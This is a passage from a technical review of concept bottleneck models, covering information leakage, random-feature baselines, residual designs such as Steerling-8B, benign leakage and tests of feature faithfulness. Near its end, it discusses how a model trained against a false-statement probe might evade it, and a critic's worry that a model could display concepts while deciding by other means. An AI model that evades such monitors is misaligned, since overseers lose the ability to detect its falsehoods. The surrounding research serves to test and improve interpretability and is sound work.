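Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues say that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* used a different mapping method on the same bird dataset and also found that the maps rarely matched the named part. The bird's eye influenced many unrelated concepts. In one photograph, the map for a dagger-shaped bill looked right, but the same pixels also affected other concepts, so a user who saw only that map would have trusted the model too much.

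How people annotate images seems to matter a great deal. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compared annotating each image separately with giving every image in a class the same annotations, using playing cards and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, models trained with class-wide annotations used almost the same regions for every concept. Models trained with separate annotations used different regions for different concepts, although some regions still lay outside the areas experts had marked. This agrees with the more direct test on birds by Saralajew and colleagues.

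### Concepts that are irrelevant to the outcome

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training g without the outcome is not enough to prevent leakage. Their outcome was whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the team removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image, like the stripes in the earlier example.

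The team trained a concept network, froze it, and trained a second network on its two scores. Half the remaining digits were odd, so a second network given the true concepts could do no better than 50%. The one trained on the scores classified 69% of the test digits correctly.

To find the source of the information, they looked at the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction is a single number that predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with this number, and the "is a 5" score −0.67. The two scores therefore roughly encoded the most useful number in the data, even though none of the images showed a 4 or a 5.

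A feature trained without any 4s is arguably not a detector for 4s. *GlanceNets* (2022) avoids this problem with a version of the test that trains the concept network on 4s and 5s. It then trains a head to classify the other digits as odd or even from the same two features, and counts any accuracy above 50% as leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues also studied a case in which the concepts were relevant but insufficient for predicting the outcome. Each data point had two input numbers and belonged to exactly one of three concepts. A head given the true concepts predicted the outcome with 74.5% accuracy. The trained concept network picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet a head trained on its frozen scores reached 95.9%. A network given the two inputs directly reached 99.3%, so the concept scores had kept almost all the information useful for predicting the outcome.

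The amount of leakage depended on the form of the scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5% with the same data and concepts. They warn against concluding from the 95.9% alone that the three concepts explain the outcome almost completely, since the figure depends on how the engineer built the concept network.

They also found inter-concept leakage in a jointly trained network with three independent concepts, where the outcome was positive when at least two of the three were present. They measured how well each feature ranked examples by each concept, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every feature scored above 0.99 on its own concept, but between 0.63 and 0.67 on the other two, where a pure feature would have scored about 0.5. The head also made one concept look more important than it was, even though the annotations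 covered everything the outcome depended on.

When the team left out the third concept, the two remaining features leaked information about it. The first two concepts determine the outcome only when they agree, which is half the time, so the best possible accuracy from them alone is 75%. The network with two features exceeded 90%. Each feature scored about 0.75 on the missing concept, despite having no annotations for it.

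*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the basic result on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the outcome. Heads that received continuous scores were highly accurate. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts.

### Features with no meaning

After testing the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which describe digits, Mahinpei and colleagues tested concepts that describe nothing. For each one, they computed a randomly weighted sum of an image's pixels and labelled the concept "present" if the sum fell below a random cut-off. They trained a network to predict these labels for images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones. The table compares heads that received the true yes-or-no labels with heads that received the network's continuous scores,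 averaged over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no labels (% correct) | Continuous scores (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76 | 59.16 |
| 2 | 65.31 | 71.57 |
| 5 | 72.19 | 80.62 |
| 10 | 73.29 | 82.69 |
| 50 | 78.18 | 89.68 |
| 100 | 78.27 | 92.39 |

A network that received all 784 pixels reached 99% accuracy, and one that received only the continuous scores for a hundred random concepts came within seven percentage points of it. The yes-or-no labels also carried a fair amount of information, so rounding the scores to labels reduces the problem but does not always remove it.

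Schmalwasser and colleagues explain how a head can do so well with meaningless features. If the features are random mixtures of a network's activations, the head can learn to undo the mixing. Suppose a frozen image network has two activations, a and b, and its original classifier computes the score for some class as 2a + b. For one photograph a = 2 and b = 1, so the score is 5. Someone now inserts a layer with two arbitrary measurements, which have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1):

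z₁ = a + b = 3

z₂ = a − b = 1

A head with the weights 1.5 and 0.5 recovers the original score:

1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5

This works for every photograph, because 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = 2a + b for all values of a and b. If the weights are u and v, matching the coefficients of a and b gives u + v = 2 and u − v = 1, so u = 1.5 and v = 0.5. Ordinary training can find these weights without anyone solving the equations, because the weights reproduce a classifier that already works.

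If the engineer calls z₁ "striped" and z₂ "yellow belly", the model seems to explain its score, with "striped" contributing 4.5 and "yellow belly" contributing 0.5. These numbers are causally correct, because setting z₁ to zero lowers the score by exactly 4.5, but the descriptions are wrong.

### When the mixing can be undone

The general version needs a few more symbols. Let h be the list of d activations for an image. The first assumption is that the activations lie in a linear subspace, meaning that they vary in only m independent directions:

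h = Us

where the columns of U are the m directions and s is a list of m numbers. The second assumption is that the original classifier is linear, so that its class scores are Wh. The bottleneck computes K features with a random matrix P,

z = σ(Ph)

and σ must be reversible, so that no two inputs give the same output. If K is at least m, a head can then calculate

Wh = WU(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(z)

Read from right to left, the formula reverses σ, recovers s, rebuilds the activations and applies the original classifier. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here is the matrix that exactly undoes PU. Such a matrix exists with probability 1 when the entries of P are independent draws from a normal distribution. If σ leaves its input unchanged, as in the example with two activations, the whole head is a single weight matrix.

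The number of features only has to match m, which may be much smaller than d. If an image network has 512 activations that vary in just 50 independent directions, 50 random features are enough. Using fewer usually loses some information, and the head can then recover the original scores exactly only if the lost information did not affect them.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than exactly in a linear subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues use an extension of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result on random projections, to argue that a moderate number of random features still preserves the distances between images. The required number grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. If the activations do lie near a curved surface, the head may need several layers to undo the mixing, and it does so only approximately.

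Even in the linear case, an exact solution can be sensitive to small errors in the features. If the two measurements had the weights (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the head would need weights of −8 and 10 to reproduce 2a + b. An error of 0.1 in the second feature would then change the score by 1. Training often penalises large weights, which makes such solutions less likely. Extra random features usually help, because the head can then use many small weights instead of a few large ones.

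### Random and meaningful concepts on CIFAR-100

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether this happens with real images, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They took a frozen image network from CLIP and added a layer of random features, each a randomly weighted sum of the network's activations. They froze that layer too and trained only a linear head, with a penalty on its weights.

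As the number of random features grew, accuracy rose toward that of a classifier with no bottleneck. A linear decoder trained to rebuild the original activations from the features also made smaller errors as features were added, as one would expect if the head was undoing the mixing.

They then compared the random features with post-hoc concept bottlenecks of the same size. The concepts came from the annotated Broden images, a public database of general knowledge, or a GPT language model. The bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than the random ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, the CUB birds and Elements.

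High accuracy therefore does not show that a bottleneck's features have any meaning, since a suitable head can reach about the same accuracy with random features. A network with correct descriptions and a head that uses them properly could be equally accurate, so one has to examine the features and the head directly to tell the two apart.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by shuffling the concept labels between training images, so that a photograph of a ship might get the labels of a frog. A model that depends on what the concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. One existing design, which takes its labels from CLIP, still did much better than guessing because its head could predict the class from the continuous scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

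### When the choice of concepts matters

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced sensible concepts with absurd ones. They used ImageNet100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, and trained each feature to match a vision-language model's rating of how well an image fits a phrase. One set of phrases consisted of random strings of letters, and another of terms from Roman law. With a linear concept layer and a linear head, both sets gave accuracy above 85%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations.

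They attribute this to the lack of anything nonlinear between the two layers. If the concept layer multiplies the activations by W_c and the head multiplies the result by W_f, the model computes

W_f W_c h = Wh

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues call the concept layer redundant, but that holds only when there are enough concepts. With two or three, the product W_f W_c could not match most classifiers for a hundred classes.

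They then made the concept network nonlinear by adding a hidden layer with a ReLU, and the choice of concepts now made a large difference. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts, and it varied more between training runs. A head on top of a nonlinear concept network cannot always recover the information it needs, so the argument about random projections does not apply to every design.

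Even so, the models with random strings must have identified more than half of the photographs, compared with 1% for guessing, since the models with relevant concepts scored above 80%. The 25-point gap is also only indirect evidence about the descriptions. Relevant phrases may give the network more informative targets to learn from, and a head can use that information whether or not each feature matches its phrase. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to check their improved models for leakage.

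## Incomplete feature sets, side channels and the case for allowing leakage

In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with a missing concept, the network needed leaked information to be accurate, because the remaining concepts did not determine the answer. Real concept lists often have such gaps. Designers then have to choose between a less accurate network and one that uses information nobody has described.

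### When the concepts do not settle the outcome

A list of concepts is complete if someone who knows their true values would learn nothing more about the outcome from the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga measures the shortfall as I(Y;X|C), where X is the photograph, Y the species and C the true concepts. By definition,

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

Suppose two equally common species both have yellow bellies and differ only in beak length, and "yellow belly" is the only concept. Knowing the belly colour leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. The photograph removes that uncertainty, so the shortfall is one bit. A head that receives only the true belly colour can do no better than chance.

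Designers can't easily avoid this, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that networks with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones, and that in specialised fields a general-purpose model may lack the relevant concepts.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) deliberately cut the list of concepts for the CUB birds from 112 to 22, and the list for AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 to 9. The table gives the percentage of photographs each model identified. The strict bottleneck passes only yes-or-no concept predictions to its head.

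| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head with true concept values | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Strict bottleneck | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Unrestricted network | 64.8 | 92.5 |

The animal results show that the concept set was incomplete. Even with the true values of all nine concepts, a linear head identified only 76.2% of the animals, while the unrestricted network identified 92.5% from the photographs.

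Birds can be identified more accurately from the true values of the 22 concepts than by an unrestricted network working from the photographs. Most of the strict bottleneck's errors must therefore come from mispredicted concepts rather than missing ones. With all 112 concepts, the same design identified 69.6% of the birds, probably because overlapping concepts help the head tolerate a few mistakes. With only 22 concepts, extra information in the features can compensate for bad concept predictions as well as for missing concepts.

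### Ways around the bottleneck

The usual remedy is to give the head something besides the described features. If the contributions add up, the score for an answer y is

ℓ_y = Σ φᵢ(y) + ρ(y)

where φᵢ(y) is the contribution of described feature i, and the residual ρ(y) is everything else. Suppose the score for "yellow warbler" is 3.0, of which "yellow belly" contributes 1.8 and "short beak" 0.5. The residual is then 0.7, and a user can see how large it is but not what it consists of.

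A hybrid bottleneck places extra units next to the concept units and trains them without annotations. Some researchers then try to match the extra units to named concepts. Another design runs a separate predictor on the frozen backbone's activations and adds its output to the concept-based prediction. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder has the same role if the engineer adds it back. Concept embedding models are harder to split this way because the same vectors represent the concepts and carry the extra information.

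With frozen features, an engineer can train the head on the concepts first, freeze it too, and then train the residual only on the remaining errors. The described contributions are then the same as they would be without a residual. If the head and the residual train together, the outcome loss does not favor the described path. A residual that reads the whole photograph can detect both yellow bellies and anything the concepts miss. In the extreme case, the equation still holds when the residual predicts the species by itself and every φᵢ is zero.

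### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied the same idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It trained the concept layer and the layers below it together from the start, so errors in predicting text could change what the features computed, unlike in frozen designs. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

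To get annotations, Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas, which labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with 33,732 concepts. Each label says that a concept appears somewhere in a short passage, but not where. The model gives every token t its own probability kₜ, and training compares the label with

P = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

which treats the tokens as independent. If a passage has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then P = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.

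After its 32 ordinary layers, the model has a list of 4,096 activations, h, for each token. The concept module splits h into a known part, a discovered part and a residual:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the activity of known concept i and Kᵢ is that concept's direction. The uⱼ and Uⱼ belong to 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers without annotations, so, as with a sparse autoencoder, any descriptions have to come afterwards. The output layer is linear, with weights W_y for token y, so the token's score splits in the same way:

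ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

As with any linear head, setting a concept's activity to zero lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution, but only if ε keeps its old value. The module defines ε as whatever is left of h, so recomputing it after the edit would restore h and cancel the change.

The same definition makes the sum exact whatever the concepts are, so exactness gives no evidence that they account for much of the score.

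### Keeping the residual small

Several parts of the training discourage the model from relying on the residual. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to match whatever the annotated concepts don't capture. Dropout randomly zeroes some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't fully depend on it.

Other measures protect the known concepts. An independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and discovered parts, and the concept loss ties the known concepts to their labels. During training, the annotations sometimes replace the model's own concept predictions, which limits the pressure on those predictions to carry extra information. Guide Labs began by replacing all the predictions, reduced the rate to half, and stopped replacing them only in a later stage of training.

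Removing the annotations too early weakened the match between concepts and their descriptions. In smaller trial models, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens each concept promotes match its description. The average reached about 3.7 when replacement stayed at half or above, but stalled near 2.6 when it fell to zero. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy alone.

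To measure how much of the prediction passes through the concept module, Madsen and colleagues divide the sizes of the known and discovered contributions by the sizes of all three parts:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

The share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage with more mathematics and code, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. The residual therefore accounted for about 11% in the final model.

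This measure pools concepts that had descriptions from the start with concepts that had none, so a share of 89% doesn't show how much the known concepts contribute. It also ignores signs, so it can understate the residual. If the known concepts contribute 5, the discovered concepts −4 and the residual 1, the measure attributes 90% to the concept module, but the final score is 2 and the residual is half of it.

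Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier design with no residual, in which the output layer received only the known and discovered parts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in models with about a billion parameters. Without the residual, the concept share was 100% by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out the residual removed almost half of the model's accuracy above chance, and Guide Labs kept it in.

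### What the concept module costs

The fairest estimates of the module's penalty come from comparing pairs of smaller models, one with the module and one without. Ismail and colleagues found a small, roughly constant penalty for a given amount of computation. Madsen and colleagues found no sign that the penalty grew over a thousandfold range of computation.

Comparisons with other developers' models are harder to interpret. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 27.9% but well behind Llama 3 8B at 55.4%. The models also differ in training data and methods, so these gaps don't show how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's scores.

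### Whether the model only looks interpretable

In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected to training the features to match labelled concepts. The critic worried that the model could learn to display the right concepts while making its decisions some other way, so the concepts would have no causal effect.

The linear path addresses the causal part of this objection, because every known concept's activity is a term in the score. But the path covers only the last step. If the 32 layers below have already computed the answer "Paris", a concept for French cities might become active as a result. The explanation would correctly show how much that concept adds to the score for "Paris", but not how the model arrived at the answer. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain those layers.

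Their steering experiments show that the last step guarantees little about the rest. To steer the model, they add a concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers and let the change carry through to later ones. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts, mainly less common ones, never became active however strong the steering was. They attribute this to the lack of such changes in training, and added a training phase that included them. The average score for how clearly the text expressed the chosen concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2.

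The linear path does not ensure that the descriptions are accurate. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss for predicting text can push known concepts to encode more than their labels cover. In the final model, promoted tokens scored an average of 3.81 out of 5 for how well they matched the descriptions. But, like the "sports" feature described earlier, a concept could promote all the right words and still encode something that its description omits.

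The independence measure worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, which means the known and discovered parts overlapped more. Even a value of zero would rule out only linear relationships between them. The critic was wrong that the concepts might have no effect on the output, but the model could still look more interpretable than it is if the concepts' descriptions are incomplete.

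### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. If the concepts are incomplete, an accurate network has to get the missing information from something other than the true concepts. He calls leakage benign if it supplies this information without interfering with the concepts.

His definition splits the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ that changes when a user intervenes, and a remainder Rᵢ that doesn't. With R standing for all the remainders together, the first condition is sufficiency:

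I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The remainders must contain nearly everything about the species that the photograph shows and the true concepts omit. In the example with two yellow-bellied species, R would have to encode beak length. The other condition, localisation, is

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The part that a user can change should add as much information about the species as the true concept would. If R also encodes belly colour, then C̄ᵢ for "yellow belly" adds too little, and correcting it may have no effect on the prediction.

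To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss for the network's errors after a user has corrected every concept:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck with each concept set to its true value and the remainders left alone, and E is the average over the training data. If f is flexible enough and the corrections change only the concept parts, the lowest possible value of this loss is

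H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training cannot change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into R, which gives sufficiency. For a bottleneck with no remainders, L_int is the loss used in independent training.

The formula does not guarantee localisation, because if R held enough information to identify every bird, L_int could reach its minimum while f ignored the concepts completely. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks avoid this because training favours simple solutions, and using a corrected value is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network with L_int and no concept loss, overwriting some of its units with true concept values during training. When they were not overwritten, those units predicted their assigned concepts fairly well, with an average ranking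 score of 0.81 (guessing gives 0.5).

### Intervention and interpretation

The main argument against leakage is that it makes interventions unreliable. On the 22-concept bird task, Espinosa Zarlenga found that whether it does depends on how the model is trained. Some leaky models became more accurate as he corrected their concepts, at least as reliably as an independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little. Others barely improved, including a hybrid model with 500 extra units. Training these models with L_int made them respond to corrections too.

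With L_int, the hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, with ranking scores of 0.937 and 0.939. The extra accuracy must therefore come largely from information in the 500 units, which have no descriptions.

He also tested whether the hybrid model uses concepts in the same way as the independent one. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the lists shared 4.31 units, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starts. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01.

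This is good evidence that the hybrid model relies on the right concepts for each species, but it does not show how much of the prediction those concepts explain. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, five concepts with a weight of 2 each can contribute at most 10 to a score, while five hundred undescribed units with a weight of 0.1 each can contribute 50 without any of them appearing in the top five.

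In reply to the interpretability objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. The second claim is too strong. A strict bottleneck that uses yes-or-no concepts may often name the wrong species, but the displayed concepts fully explain its prediction because they alone determine it. A hybrid model, by contrast, can give different answers for two photographs with identical displayed concepts.

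The safety objection is that leakage can let a network rely on misleading patterns, such as a background that often appears with a species, and that interventions may stop working when the data change. He considers these concerns legitimate but treats them as general problems of neural networks. They matter more in a concept model if people chose it to catch such patterns. A user can notice a concept that makes no sense for a species, but not a background cue hidden among 500 unnamed units. Aiming for sufficiency even favours including the cue if it helps identify the species in the training data.

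### A residual that responds to corrections

In most residual designs, correcting a concept leaves the undescribed units as they were. Marcou and colleagues built a model in which the correction changes them too. It treats the raw scores of the concepts and the extra units as draws from a joint normal distribution, and learns how they vary together. With one concept and one extra unit, correcting the concept's score from its predicted mean μ_c to a new value z_c moves the extra unit's mean to

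μ_r + (σ_rc / σ_c²)(z_c − μ_c)

where σ_rc is the covariance between the two scores and σ_c² is the variance of the concept's score. If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1 and a correction raises the concept's score by 3, the extra unit's mean rises by 1.5.

With 20 extra units and L_int, the model identified 68.2% of the birds on the 22-concept task, about 20 percentage points more than the strict bottleneck. On the nine-concept animal task it reached 91.8%, close to the unrestricted network. After the team corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90%, higher than the 84.9% that the true concepts achieve alone, so the extra units must add information the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the researchers, so the study supports his argument but is not an independent test of it.

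Without L_int, a model with 20 extra units in the residual still responded to corrections, but one with 500 hardly did. With L_int, both responded strongly. The concept predictions were similar throughout, so checking them would not have revealed that corrections had little effect on the 500-unit model without L_int.

L_int may help particularly on the birds because corrections there are unusually informative. The annotations describe whole species, so a corrected concept can help identify the species even when the feature isn't visible. The animal annotations also describe whole species, but the model can identify 92.5% of the animals from the photographs alone, so there is less to gain from using the concepts. Consistent with this, L_int changed the model's response to corrections less on the animals.

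Updating the residual also makes interventions harder to explain. When a user corrects "yellow belly", part of the change in the prediction now comes from units without descriptions. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the learned covariances could help researchers work out what those units encode, but leave this to future work.

### Training pressure and undescribed parts

The model with 500 extra units shows how training for accuracy can move a prediction into parts of the model that nobody has described. Researchers disagree about whether the same thing happens when developers use interpretability tools to guide training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, which develops such tools, outlines a way to split each training update into its effects on labelled features and choose which effects to keep. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in the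 style of a pirate could learn the arithmetic without the style.

Goodfire concedes that deleting the pirate feature's direction from the update fails because the model learns to represent the style another way. Critics argue that any method of choosing among labelled components has the same weakness. Unless people can identify and correctly interpret every component, the critics say, training pressure will shift to the ones they missed.

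Goodfire replies that some methods have held up in its experiments so far. To reduce false statements, it trained a language model using rewards from a probe that detects them, and ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training can't alter the copy's activations to fool the probe, so it can raise the reward only by changing the text the model writes. According to Goodfire, this worked over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect false statements from the trained model's own activations.

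Freezing the copy removes one way to evade the probe, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the probe doesn't detect. The probe still works on the trained model, which is evidence that training didn't move the information it detects to somewhere it can't read. But the probe tests for only one kind of behaviour, so this result can't rule out changes in parts of the model that no tool describes. Goodfire suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing, but notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent features, which limits how independent such a test can be.

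## Tests that tell a faithful feature from a merely predictive one

Goodfire's probe showed that information about false statements could still be read from the trained model's activations. That is one of the weaker claims researchers can make about a feature. Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels, which the table shows for a "yellow belly" feature.

| Level | Claim | Evidence that can support it |
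|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about belly colour | Any decoder that does better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can recover belly colour to within a set error | A probe of that kind |
| 3. Identification | The feature's direction matches the one in which the network stores belly colour | Comparison with known directions, usually in artificial data |
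| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Running the network on the reconstruction |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the output by the claimed route | An intervention on the feature |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account of the feature predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to | New interventions |

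Evidence for a higher level does not always establish the lower ones. For example, changing a feature may change the output even if nobody has shown that the network itself uses that feature's direction. The levels also concern activations and outputs more than the words used to describe a feature, so testing a description requires additional data, usually the concept's true values on a set of photographs.

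### What a probe leaves open

A probe that predicts belly colour accurately shows that the information is accessible. But because the probe never changes the network, it cannot show that later layers use that information. A linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random weights. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Karvonen and colleagues on models that read chess transcripts. Probes for castling rights still scored 0.89 on a model with random weights, because those rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

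A unit can also detect something accurately but have very little influence on the model's output. The survey also covers work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found single units that detect French text in language models of different sizes. Removing one such unit raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

A failed probe is weak evidence too. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is present in 1% of photographs, independently of the other. A decoder that reads 1 as the first feature and −1 as the second is wrong only when both are present, about once in 10,000 photographs. But the best linear decoder explains only half the variance in either feature, however rare they are. The linear probe's result would therefore suggest that the network stores these features badly, even though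 a slightly more flexible decoder can recover them almost perfectly.

### Scoring what else a feature encodes

Leakage scores measure the information that a description omits. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the feature's value, cᵢ the concept's true value and y the outcome. The score is the feature's surplus information about the outcome, as a share of the outcome's total uncertainty. Their inter-concept leakage score compares two features in a similar way:

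ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

In the earlier example with four equally common species, one for each combination of belly colour and beak length, H(y) is two bits. Suppose the "yellow belly" feature has four values that reveal both properties. It carries two bits about the species, while the true belly colour carries one, so its CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the "long beak" feature encodes only the true beak length, the two features share one bit, and their ICL is 1/√(2 × 1), or about 0.71. The ICL between the true values would be zero, because belly colour and beak length are independent here.

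Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of models chosen to have nearly identical accuracy but different responses to corrected concepts. They measured the response with an intervention score, where zero is ideal and higher values mean that accuracy falls when the head receives true concepts. The data sets are artificial, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Data set | Concept accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Intervention score |
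|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.3 and 99.5 | 99.0 and 99.1 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| dSprites | 99.3 and 99.2 | 96.5 and 96.5 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

In the 3dshapes pair, both models predicted every concept and outcome correctly, yet one would lose two thirds of its accuracy if a user supplied the true concepts. The leakage scores identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

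Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and it was 0.72 on the CUB birds. ICL's correlations were slightly lower overall. An older measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's representation, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. These correlations support the new scores only to the extent that the intervention score is a good measure of leakage, and it misses some leakage.

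Parisini and colleagues also treat models with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by definition, and they take the near-zero leakage scores of such models as evidence that their scores work. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, disagree, citing Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that yes-or-no concepts leak too, though less. A yes-or-no "yellow belly" prediction that depends on the bird's head can still carry information about the species that the true belly colour does not, so the disagreement is only partly about definitions.

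Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional measure introduced earlier, I(Y;Ĉ|C), by training two classifiers to predict the outcome, one from the true concepts alone and the other from both the true concepts and the features. The difference between their average losses estimates the leakage. In artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally moved in the right direction, but their size depended on the kind of classifier, and some were negative, which the true value cannot be. The method also underestimates leakage when the second classifier cannot extract the leaked information.

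A simpler test in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* starts with the concepts least correlated with the outcome. It trains one linear classifier on their true values and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the extra accuracy must come from something besides the concepts.

All these scores measure what a feature encodes, so they are evidence at the lowest two levels. If a head gives a leaky feature zero weight, the information leaked through that feature doesn't affect the head's output, but the feature's leakage score stays the same.

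### Matching the network's output

At the fourth level, researchers replace part of a network, or all of it, and check that the output stays the same. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, replaced whole networks with linear surrogates trained to copy their predictions. If N(x) is the network's prediction and s(x) the surrogate's, the fidelity is

1 − E[(N(x) − s(x))²] / Var(N(x))

which is 1 for a perfect copy. On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. But it explained only 67% of the variation in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted to the costs directly.

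A model can also be faithful without predicting well. Here, the surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but predicted the outcome worse than an ordinary linear model, probably because it learned from the network's predictions, errors included, and could not reproduce the nonlinear part that made the network accurate.

Fidelity can even stay the same while the surrogate goes from less accurate than the network to more accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices only from areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest tenth. Its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the richest. High fidelity is therefore no reason to trust a prediction, although it may be a reason to trust an explanation of how the network made it.

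Even that needs care, because a surrogate can match the network's outputs on ordinary inputs but respond differently to changes, as in the earlier example of recognising French.

### Removing a feature

Suppose an explanation gives a feature a weight of 2 for "yellow warbler", and the feature's value on one photograph is 1.5. Setting the feature to zero (ablating it) should then lower the species' score by 2 × 1.5 = 3.0. If the score falls by only 0.4, the explanation is off by 2.6 and is causally unfaithful, unless the stated tolerance is that wide. The feature may still be an excellent predictor of the species, because its mutual information with the species does not depend on how the later layers use it.

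One possible cause is a backup feature. Suppose the later layers compute the score as twice the larger of two features, with values 1.5 and 1.3. Removing the first lowers the score only from 3.0 to 2.6, because the score then depends on the second.

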